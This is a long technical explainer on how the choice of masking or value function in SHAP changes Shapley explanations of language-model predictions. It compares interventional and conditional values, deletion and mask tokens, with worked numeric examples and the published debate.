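# Masking choices in SHAP for text: which Shapley explanations measure the model and which measure the data

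## Shapley values for one language-model prediction, and why absence must be defined

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among the parts of the input. Each part's share is its Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a text, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. If a classifier rates a restaurant review as 97% likely to be positive, SHAP gives each token a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between 97% and the model's rating when every token is absent.

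A token's Shapley value comes from comparing the model's output when the token is present with its output when the token is absent. But a language model only maps sequences of tokens to outputs and has no built-in definition of an absent token, so whoever computes the value must choose what stands for "this review without the word *delicious*". It could be a shorter sentence, a sentence with a placeholder in the gap, or an average over many sentences with other words there. These choices give different Shapley values for the same prediction. Depending on the choice, the values may describe the model as a function from texts to scores, what the model learned in training, or which words tend to occur together.

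### One text and one score

SHAP explains one text at a time, and the output it explains must be a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of one class. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), for example, explains the probability of the model's predicted label. A common alternative is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that probability.

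The choice of scale can change which token ranks higher. A token that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 contributes 0.10 in probability and about 0.41 in log-odds. A token that raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 contributes only 0.01 in probability but about 0.70 in log-odds. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that in simple statistical models, explanations of the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision could also differ in the sign of a feature's contribution and in which feature ranked first.

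For a model that generates text, the analyst can fix a continuation and use its log-probability as the score, so that the same input always gives the same number. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the score might be the log-probability that the model assigns to "Paris" as the next word. For a longer continuation, the score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier tokens.

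*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) scores the model's answer to each reduced version of a prompt by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt. Because the model samples its words at random, the same reduced prompt can receive different scores at different points in the calculation. The paper proves that the shares then need not add up to the total. Reusing the first answer for each reduced prompt restores the sum.

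### The formula, and a case by hand

In the language of game theory, the tokens are players. A coalition S is a subset of the tokens that counts as present while the others count as absent. The value function v assigns a score v(S) to every coalition, including the empty coalition ∅ and the full set N of all n tokens. The marginal contribution of token i to a coalition S is the change in score when i joins it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these changes:

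$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i when the tokens join one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore a token's average contribution over all orders in which the tokens could join.

With two tokens there are only two orders. Take the phrase "not good" and a sentiment classifier whose score is the probability of a positive review. Suppose that some definition of absence gives these four values:

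| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 |

Adding "not" first moves the score from 0.5 to 0.4, a contribution of −0.1, while adding it after "good" moves the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a contribution of −0.7. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.4. "Good" contributes +0.4 when added first and −0.2 when added second, so its Shapley value is +0.1. The two Shapley values sum to −0.3, the change in score from 0.5 to 0.2.

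Removing one word at a time from the full phrase would give −0.7 for "not" and −0.2 for "good". These add up to −0.9, three times the change that needs explaining, and they make "good" look like a negative word. Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging each word's effect over all the orders in which the words can be added.

The exact formula needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which means more than a million scores for a text of 20 tokens. Practical tools sample coalitions instead, but the samples can be far too few to give stable results. Yang and colleagues used KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method, to explain a version of the language model BERT trained to classify Yelp reviews. With 200 samples per review, the token rankings from runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.16. With 8,000 samples, it rose to 0.63. Anyone comparing two explanations of a text should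 first rule out this noise. More samples bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values for the chosen v, but they don't remove differences caused by choosing a different v.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Shapley's rule owes much of its standing to a theorem. It is the only rule for dividing credit that has all of the following properties in every game:

- Completeness, also called efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).
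- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal credit.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each token's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for those two.
- The dummy axiom: a token that changes no coalition's score when it joins receives zero.

Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero, since a group with no members earns nothing, but a language model may well return a nonzero score for an empty text. Naudot and colleagues point out that this does no harm, because subtracting v(∅) from every score leaves all the marginal contributions unchanged.

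*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. It starts with a game in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains every member of some group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change a score, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them an equal share of the 1. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes the credits for every such function.

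*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, restated the theorem with a different list of properties and wrongly argued that symmetry was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave as a counterexample a rule that adds the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, and credits each feature with its contribution in that order. This rule has the three properties on the 2017 list, but for a product of three identical features it gives essentially all the credit to whichever is added last. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a corrected version that restores a symmetry condition. The correction matters for the mathematics but has little bearing on how absence is defined.

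### The theorem does not choose v

Every property in the list is about v, the function that scores each coalition. The theorem takes those scores as given, however they were produced. Lundberg and Lee's version likewise holds for a given mapping from coalitions to model inputs. A different mapping gives another set of Shapley values, which is unique for that mapping.

Only v(N), the model's score on the actual text with every token present, comes directly from the model. For every other coalition, the analyst needs a rule for removing the absent tokens. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) separates this rule from two other choices, which output to explain and how to summarise the effects of removal, and sorts 26 explanation methods by all three. Shapley's formula is only a way to summarise those effects, so it can be used with any removal rule.

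Studies of text models and of models that combine text with images already use the same Shapley formula with different rules for removing tokens. Yang and colleagues replace absent tokens with [PAD], a symbol that normally fills unused space at the end of an input. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses a masking token and leaves the model's special tokens untouched. Naudot and colleagues keep only the selected parts of the prompt, which leaves an empty string when no parts are selected. *CausalPrune* (2026) sets absent tokens to zero and then describes the result as "the unique value function" with Shapley's properties, but Shapley's theorem shows only that the averaging rule is unique and gives no reason to prefer zeros to [PAD].

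How much the removal rule can matter is clearest in a model small enough to check by eye. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a firm that hires furniture movers with a model that has two inputs: whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. The model recommends every man and no woman, and ignores lifting. In the imagined data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The prediction to explain is a recommendation, with score 1, for a man who lifts well. Merrick and Taly computed its Shapley values exactly, with no sampling error, under the removal rules of several published methods, including these:

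| Method | What replaces an absent feature | Credit for "male" | Credit for "lifts well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as defined in 2017 | values from applicants who share the present features | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KernelSHAP | values from all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| IME, an earlier Shapley method | every possible value, equally often | 0.50 | 0.00 |

All the rows are correct Shapley values. The total being divided also differs, because the score with everything absent is 0.9 under the first two rules and 0.5 under the last. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find it at once in the KernelSHAP row, but the row for the 2017 definition would suggest that the model gives sex and lifting equal weight.

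### Dummies of the game and dummies of the model

A credit of 0.05 for an input that the model ignores does not breach the dummy axiom here, because adding that input can change the average score. With both features absent, the average score is 0.9, the share of men among the applicants. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so adding "lifts well" first raises the average to 1, a contribution of 0.1. Adding it after "male" contributes nothing, because the score is already 1. The average of the two contributions is 0.05.

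So lifting changes v, although it cannot change the model's output f. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, resolve the apparent paradox by noting that Shapley's axiom applies to the function on coalitions, v, while people who want an explanation usually care about the function the model computes, f. Token i is a dummy of the game v if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S that excludes i. A position in the text is a dummy of the model f if changing the token there, with the rest of the input held fixed, never changes the output.

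Sundararajan and Najmi require that a dummy of the model, meaning a feature the model ignores, get zero credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that this is a new axiom and that a method can fail it while satisfying all of Shapley's. In discussions of SHAP, "the dummy property" generally means this newer requirement on f. Whether an explanation has the property depends on the removal rule. If the rule replaces every absent token with the same fixed symbol and leaves everything else in place, the property holds, because swapping an ignored token for the symbol cannot change the output and so the token's marginal contributions are all zero.

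A placeholder can also hide a word's influence. Suppose a classifier treats the placeholder exactly as it treats the word "great". Replacing "great" with the placeholder then never changes the score, so "great" receives no credit, even though replacing it with "awful" would reverse the prediction. A Shapley value of zero is evidence that the model ignores a word only if the replacement could have changed the score.

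### The 2017 definition of SHAP

Lundberg and Lee did choose a value function. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

where X is an input drawn at random from the data and x is the input under explanation. In words, v(S) is the model's average score over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. They gave a practical reason for taking an average at all: most models cannot accept inputs with arbitrary parts missing.

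This expectation is hard to compute because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution. Lundberg and Lee therefore simplified it by treating the features as independent, which lets us draw values for the absent features from the whole dataset, regardless of the present ones. If we also assume the model is linear, we can replace each absent feature with its average.

The first simplification changes the value function unless the features are independent. In the hiring example, this step alone lowers the credit for lifting from 0.05 to 0.00. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the value function that each method proposes with the one its algorithm approximates. The two differ for KernelSHAP, which is defined with a conditional expectation but computed without one. The name SHAP thus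 covered two value functions from the start, and researchers have since disagreed about which is right and which is the approximation. Sundararajan and Najmi add that the original appeal to Shapley's axioms did not justify the choice of a conditional expectation.

For language, independence is an especially poor assumption. Words predict their neighbours, and much of what a language model learns consists of such regularities.

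### A two-word test case

A very small text classifier makes it possible to compare definitions of absence by hand. The text is "San Francisco", with one token for each word. The classifier reads only the second position, and its score depends on what it finds there:

| Second position | Score |
|---|---|
| "Francisco" | 1 |
| any other word | 0 |
| nothing | 0 |
| [MASK] | 0.3 |

[MASK] is a special symbol that some language models use to mark a hidden word. It did not appear in this classifier's training data, so no training example constrained the score for it, and the 0.3 could as easily have been 0 or 0.8.

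In the data, "Francisco" is the second word in 1% of all texts and in 60% of texts that begin with "San". The word "San" is therefore strong evidence about what comes next, but the classifier never reads the first position, so that position is a dummy of the model in the sense defined above.

The two words form four coalitions. When both are present, the score is 1 under any definition of absence, because that is the classifier's output on the real text. The other three scores depend on the definition. When only "San" is present, the second position could hold nothing, [MASK], a word drawn from all texts, or a word drawn from texts that begin with "San". When both words are absent, the definition must specify what replaces the whole text. When only "Francisco" is present, it must also specify whether the word stays in the second position.

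## Interventional and conditional value functions: what "true to the model" and "true to the data" mean

Two value functions dominate the debate over SHAP. When only "San" is present, the interventional one averages the classifier's scores over second words from all texts, while the conditional one averages them only over second words from texts that begin with "San".

### Two averages over the absent words

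Let x be the text under explanation, x_S its present tokens, and z a possible filling of the other positions. For text, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\sum_z p(z)\,f(x_S,z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\sum_z p(z\mid x_S)\,f(x_S,z)$$

The conditional formula is the 2017 definition of SHAP, written out as a sum. Here p(z) is the share of all texts that have the filling z in the absent positions, and p(z | x_S) is the same share among only the texts that have the present tokens in their places. Each filling comes whole from one text, so the absent tokens keep their usual relations with one another. The interventional version removes only the dependence between the absent tokens and the present ones.

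The names for the two value functions vary. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that other researchers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational". Many papers also use "Shapley values" to mean only one of the two. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves out the interventional one, although KernelSHAP computes the interventional version.

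If the tokens are independent, p(z | x_S) equals p(z), so the two sums give the same Shapley values for every model. Otherwise the values generally differ.

In the "San Francisco" example, the score with nothing present is 0.01 under both definitions, because "Francisco" is the second word in 1% of texts. With "Francisco" present the score is 1, since the classifier reads nothing else. Only the score for "San" alone differs:

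| Tokens present | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "San" | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| "Francisco" | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional value function, "San" adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0, and "Francisco" gets 0.99. Under the conditional value function, "San" adds 0.59 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of 0.295. "Francisco" adds 0.99 when it joins first and 0.40 when it joins second, an average of 0.695. The two words' Shapley values add up to 0.99 under both value functions.

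Like "lifts well" in the hiring example, "San" gets conditional credit because it makes "Francisco", which the model does read, more likely. The 0.59 is the difference between the 60% of texts beginning with "San" that continue with "Francisco" and the 1% of all texts that contain "Francisco". If only 1% of the texts beginning with "San" continued with "Francisco", "San" would have a conditional value of zero under the same classifier.

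### Linear models, loans and genes

The phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data" come from the title of a paper by Chen and colleagues, who argue that neither value function is right in general. They say interventional values are true to the model and suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values are true to the data and suit questions about the world the data came from. They argue this using linear models, f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + b, for which the two can be compared exactly.

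For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the feature's average in the data. When feature i joins a coalition, its term in the sum changes from βᵢμᵢ to βᵢxᵢ and no other term moves, so its contribution is the same in every order. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had derived this formula for independent features. Under the interventional value function it also holds for correlated ones.

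Conditional values have no such simple form, because adding a feature also changes the expected value of every absent feature correlated with it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3 regardless of correlation. The conditional values are the same if the features are independent, but correlated features share credit. Suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both. If x₂ joins before x₃, it contributes its own 2 and raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to 0.8, which adds another 2.4, for a total of 4.4. If x₂ joins after x₃, its expected value is already 0.8, so it adds only 0.4. The average is 2.4, and the same calculation gives 2.6 for x₃. As the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 2.5. In the simulations, stronger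 correlation also made the estimates of conditional values converge more slowly.

Chen and colleagues then found the "San" effect in real data. Using a US health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body-mass index. When they included body-mass index among the features to explain, it received no interventional credit, but it did receive conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses. The other features' credit fell accordingly. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates even when that feature isn't an input. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find these correlates.

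"True to the Model or True to the Data?" trains a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. It ranks each applicant's features by Shapley value, then sets as many as ten of them, in that order, to their averages in the data. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Interventional values were therefore the better guide for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. But the test favoured them by construction, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The experiment shows how much conditional values can mislead someone who plans to change an input, but it gives little evidence about which changes are realistic for an applicant.

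In the gene experiment, the aim was to explain the data. Chen and colleagues used activity measurements for 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one at each position in the list. If the Lasso drops a causal gene and keeps a correlated one, the causal gene gets an interventional value of zero but can still get a nonzero conditional value.

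Changing the model recovered causal genes about as well as changing the value function. Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty lets correlated features share the weight, and its interventional values recovered more causal genes than the Lasso's did. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore save time by choosing a more suitable model instead of computing conditional values.

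### Credit for inputs that the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional values are right in principle, because an explanation should identify what causes the program's output. They distinguish the features of a real object from the inputs that someone feeds into the program. In the real world, an author who has written "San" will often write "Francisco" next. In the program, the two words are separate inputs, and typing "San" into the first position does not change the second. Setting the inputs in S by hand while the rest vary as usual gives exactly the interventional average:

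$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\,]=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,]$$

Here Y is the program's output, "do" is the standard notation in causal theory for an intervention, and X_S̄ stands for the inputs outside S. The argument assumes only that the inputs cause the output, so it requires no knowledge of how the words influence one another in the world. On this view, the conditional value is mistaken because it is based on observing "San" rather than on inserting it, and KernelSHAP's supposed approximation was correct from the start. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve it.

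Sundararajan and Najmi give a practical version of the objection. Suppose a fairness rule forbids a model from using some feature, and the model doesn't use it. Conditional values may still give that feature substantial credit, and an auditor who relies on them may conclude that the model violates the rule. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that those seven still received conditional credit.

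Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to estimate the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation is the estimate that minimizes expected squared error. Someone who sees "San" and knows English should expect the classifier's score to be about 0.60. The interventional value of 0.01 doesn't reflect that knowledge. On this account, "San" deserves credit because it carries information about the score, even though it does not affect it.

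The two positions give different answers because they address different questions. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) show that either question can be the more important one. They imagine a risk score that copies its first input and ignores its second, although the two are correlated. In a court, the first input is whether a convict has reoffended before and the second is race. The convict can fairly demand an explanation that gives race no credit, since the score does not use it. In a hospital, the first input is a high heart rate and the second is obesity. They think the patient's explanation should give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the score.

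The hospital example relies on a causal link, however. Conditional values would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both conditions and losing weight did not change the heart rate. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore proposes a different value function, which sets the known features by intervention and lets their effects spread to the other features. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive but use conditional values because people seldom know the causal relations among their features.

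### Models that agree on all the data

Supporters of conditional values argue that interventional values can also make audits misleading. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that two models can give the same output on every realistic input and still differ on unrealistic ones. Conditional values are the same for both models because they use only realistic inputs, but interventional values can differ because they also depend on how each model handles feature combinations that never occur.

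Suppose we change the test case so that the tokenizer splits "Francisco" into the tokens "Franc" and "isco", and neither ever appears in the data without the other. Classifier A detects "Franc" and classifier B detects "isco". They give the same output on every text in the data. Interventional values give the whole 0.99 to "Franc" for classifier A and to "isco" for classifier B, while conditional values give the two tokens equal credit for both classifiers.

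Frye and colleagues regard the conditional result as a strength, because differences that never show up in real data can hide a model's bias. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional credit for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero in the new model. The conditional explanations of the two models stayed similar. An auditor who saw only the interventional values would have cleared the new model, even though it treated almost everyone as the old one had.

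That zero still correctly shows that changing only the recorded sex no longer changes the new model's output. The network evidently reached nearly the same predictions through features that correlate with sex. A law against using sex as an input would therefore require a different test than a law against unequal outcomes. The difference between classifiers A and B can also affect predictions. If a user types "Francesco" and the tokenizer splits it into "Franc" and "esco", classifier A returns 1 and classifier B returns 0. Interventional values would have revealed this risk beforehand, unlike conditional values.

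### Benchmarks that assume the answer

Both sides have run experiments to show that their values are more accurate, but several of these assume their conclusion. Aas and colleagues note that explanations generally have no known right answer, so they simulated data and took the exact conditional Shapley values as the truth. In a test with a linear model fitted to three correlated features, KernelSHAP had larger errors than all of their conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best conditional estimator.

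Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but they took the interventional formula αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the truth, where αⱼ is the feature's coefficient, and found that interventional values were more accurate. In the earlier example with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the explanation (1, 2, 3) would be exact by their standard and an error by the other paper's. These simulations are useful for comparing ways of estimating a chosen quantity, but they cannot settle which quantity to choose. The warning by Olsen and colleagues that assuming independence gives biased estimates doesn't settle it either, because the bias is relative to the conditional value.

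The choice can matter in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and summed the credit within each of twelve groups of correlated features. For one customer, the same group was the largest source of increased risk under the conditional estimate and the largest source of reduced risk under KernelSHAP. They trust the conditional estimate because of the simulations, but acknowledge that the true values are unknown.

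An experiment by Frye and colleagues comes closer to an independent test. They generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite value of that variable. A detector learned to separate the outliers perfectly. Because this mismatch defines an outlier, they counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the largest credits. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

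The interventional method failed because combining values from two ordinary points often creates the mismatch that the detector looks for. A detector of garbled text would pose the same problem, since pasting random words into a sentence garbles it. Here, though, a correct explanation is one that identifies what makes the point unusual in the data, and even Chen and colleagues would recommend conditional values for that kind of question.

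### Objections to both value functions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They object that interventional values require the model's output on inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model has two ordinary features and a third that is always their product. Replacing the third without regard to the others almost always produces an impossible input, and the model's output on it need not reflect anything the model learned. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair. Replacing part of a sentence with random words likewise gives a language model an input unlike its training data.

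Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but the conditional distributions they need are usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if these distributions are estimated from matching examples in the data, and every feature value of an input is unique, all features get equal shares of the credit, whatever the model does. The only match for any nonempty coalition is the input itself, so the first feature added in each ordering gets all the credit. Text has a similar problem, because a combination of several words from a long review may occur in no other review. The analyst then needs a second model to estimate the data distribution, and its errors affect the explanation.

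The credit also depends on which features count as players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature changes the conditional credit of the others, even if the model behaves the same on all real data. Splitting "Francisco" into "Franc" and "isco" has this effect. "San" adds nothing once either piece is present, and it comes before both pieces in only a third of the orders, whereas it came before the whole word in half. Its conditional credit therefore drops from 0.295 to 0.197. Each piece gets 0.397, and their sum of 0.793 is higher than the 0.695 that the whole word received. Under the interventional value function, the credit for "San" stays at zero.

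*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) offers a way to handle redundant features when one causes another. The analyst averages only over the orders in which causes join before their effects, rather than over all orders, so a fully redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on what the analyst already believes about causes. It is also unclear how to apply the method to two halves of a word, since neither causes the other.

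Some of their criticism applies no matter how the analyst removes features. For example, if a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero, then every incomplete coalition scores zero. Each feature therefore receives f(x)/d, even if one value is far larger than the rest. The interventional and conditional values both give this result because the features are independent.

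Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a fatal flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper setting. This answers the objection that the values contradict each other, but it doesn't solve the practical problems. For those, they suggest rewriting the model's inputs as independent underlying factors, so that the two value functions agree and every combination of factors is possible, but there is no obvious way to do this for the words of a sentence.

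### How far the slogan holds

Interventional values also depend on the data, because the replacements come from background texts. If "Francisco" were the second word in 20% of the background texts, as it might be in a collection of Californian travel reviews, its interventional value would fall from 0.99 to 0.80 with no change to the classifier. Only the value for "San" would stay the same, at zero, whatever the background. Similarly, in the linear formula, βᵢ comes from the model and μᵢ from the data.

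Sundararajan and Najmi criticize this dependence as a failure of symmetry. In their example, a model adds two independent features that both equal 2 in the input, yet the features receive different credit because the value 2 is more common for one than for the other. Janzing and colleagues answer that the credits explain why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its average contributes more to that difference. This answer is reasonable for an explanation relative to the average, but it means that the credits partly describe the data.

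Interventional methods differ in how they draw the absent features. KernelSHAP draws them all from one example, while other methods draw each feature separately. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always both 0 or both 1, equally often. Its average output is 0.5 if we draw the features together and 0.25 if we draw them separately. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), so the credits add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

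Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces every absent feature with its value in one fixed reference input. This method needs no background distribution and keeps the dummy property, but someone must choose the reference. They see some benefit in having that choice. For a rejected loan applicant, the reference could have the same age as the applicant, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change. They also prove that conditional values can come arbitrarily close to the baseline values if we invent a suitable distribution, so the formal difference between the approaches is the choice of distribution.

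Conditional values depend on the model as well as the data, because their formula contains f. If the classifier returned 0.5 for every text, "San" would get no conditional credit, however well it predicted "Francisco". Michiels and colleagues therefore disagree with the slogan and describe conditional values as true to both the model and the data.

Frye and colleagues point out that if a model predicts the true probability of a label y for every input, the conditional value function becomes p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the present features, and f no longer appears. They checked this on survey data by training a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values, averaged over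 the data. Conditional values can therefore show which features predict the label, but only to the extent that the model is accurate. If the model has learned something false, its conditional values reflect both its mistakes and the real correlations.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) revises the dummy axiom, which conditional values fail, to cover both the model and the data. Under the revised axiom, a feature must receive zero credit if changing it affects neither the model's output nor how probable the input is. Replacing "San" can change how probable the text is, so the axiom allows it to receive credit. This makes the mixture of model and data explicit, but readers still cannot tell how much of a score comes from the model.

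### Splitting the conditional value in two

Michiels and colleagues try to separate the two sources. They build on a division into direct and indirect effects from *Causal Shapley Values*, but they use ordinary conditional probabilities and so need no causal knowledge. When token i joins the coalition S, let R be the positions that are still absent. The contribution of i splits into an interventional part and a dependence part:

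$$\text{interventional part}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S\,]-\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid x_S\,]$$

$$\text{dependence part}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S,x_i\,]-\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S\,]$$

In the first step, we put token i in its place but draw the remaining tokens as if we had not seen it. In the second, we let token i change our expectations about the remaining tokens. The two parts add up to the conditional contribution, and averaging each over all orders splits the Shapley value:

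| Token | Interventional part | Dependence part | Conditional Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "San" | 0 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| "Francisco" | 0.695 | 0 | 0.695 |

All the credit for "San" now appears as dependence. Michiels and colleagues prove that the interventional part is always zero for a feature the model ignores, so the split restores the dummy property for that part. An auditor can see from the first row that the classifier does not use "San" but that the word still predicts its score.

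The interventional part still depends partly on the data. "Francisco" gets 0.695 here, compared with an ordinary interventional value of 0.99. When "San" is already present, the calculation compares the real second word with the words that usually follow "San", which uses the 60% from the data. For the same reason, the interventional parts add up to 0.695 rather than the full score change of 0.99.

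Michiels and colleagues ran a version of the loan experiment on a linear model of Boston house prices. For 200 towns, they replaced the features that most lowered the predicted price. When they replaced each feature with its overall average, choosing features by ordinary interventional values raised the predicted price fastest. When they instead used the feature's expected value given the town's unchanged features, choosing by the interventional parts worked best. Both results follow from the formulas for linear models. The second kind of replacement may be more realistic, since a town's crime rate is tied to its other circumstances.

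The split takes at least as much computation as conditional values, because both parts require samples from the conditional distribution. Michiels and colleagues used simple statistical distributions for tables with a modest number of columns. For text, the samples must come from a generator that can fill in plausible words around any set of present tokens. Michiels and colleagues recommend ordinary interventional values when no reasonable estimate of the distribution is available, or when the only question is how the inputs affect the output.

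## Deletion, mask tokens and attention masks: what each does to the input

Averaging over many replacement texts takes many model runs, so most tools for text instead edit the input once for each coalition and use the model's score on the edited text as v(S). How much the choice of edit matters depends on how a transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models, processes its input.

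A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and also encodes the token's position. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to, with weights that add up to 1. In BERT, every position can attend to the whole text. In models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2 and Llama, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A token therefore affects the score through its embedding and by taking up a position and a share of the attention. Removal operations differ in which of these effects they remove.

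### Deleting the token

Deletion joins the remaining tokens into a shorter text. Every token after a deleted one shifts to an earlier position, which changes its position information in models that number positions, such as BERT or GPT-2. In models that encode the distances between tokens, such as Llama, only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of the deletion change.

If the tool passes on the shorter text as a string, the tokenizer splits it again, possibly into different tokens. Suppose it originally split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Deleting "believ" leaves "unable", a different word that may have its own token. If it does, the model receives neither "un" nor "able", although both were supposed to be present.

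In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) present a method for reducing bias that compares a prompt with a copy that hides words for gender, race or religion. They avoid deleting these words because, they argue, deletion alters the syntax and the pattern of attention. Instead, they replace a word of k tokens with k copies of a neutral symbol, which keeps all the other tokens in place.

Deletion needs no special symbol and no access to the model's internals, so it works with any model that accepts text. It can also leave text that a person might have written, as when "very" is removed from "a very good film". But most coalitions lack many tokens, so deletion usually leaves fragments such as "a film".

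### Putting a symbol in the gap

Replacing a token with a mask token keeps the input's length and positions unchanged. BERT learned its embedding for [MASK] in pre-training, when it was trained to predict hidden words from their context. The default settings in NVIDIA's code for BERT-style training select 15% of the tokens and replace 80% of those with [MASK], so it fills about 12% of the positions in training. A Shapley calculation masks about half the tokens on average.

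[MASK] also carries information for such a model. In pre-training, the model learned to use the surrounding words to predict the word that [MASK] replaced. A classifier built on BERT may therefore treat "San [MASK]" somewhat like "San Francisco", even though the analyst meant to remove "Francisco". "San" would then receive credit because the model itself has learned which words follow it.

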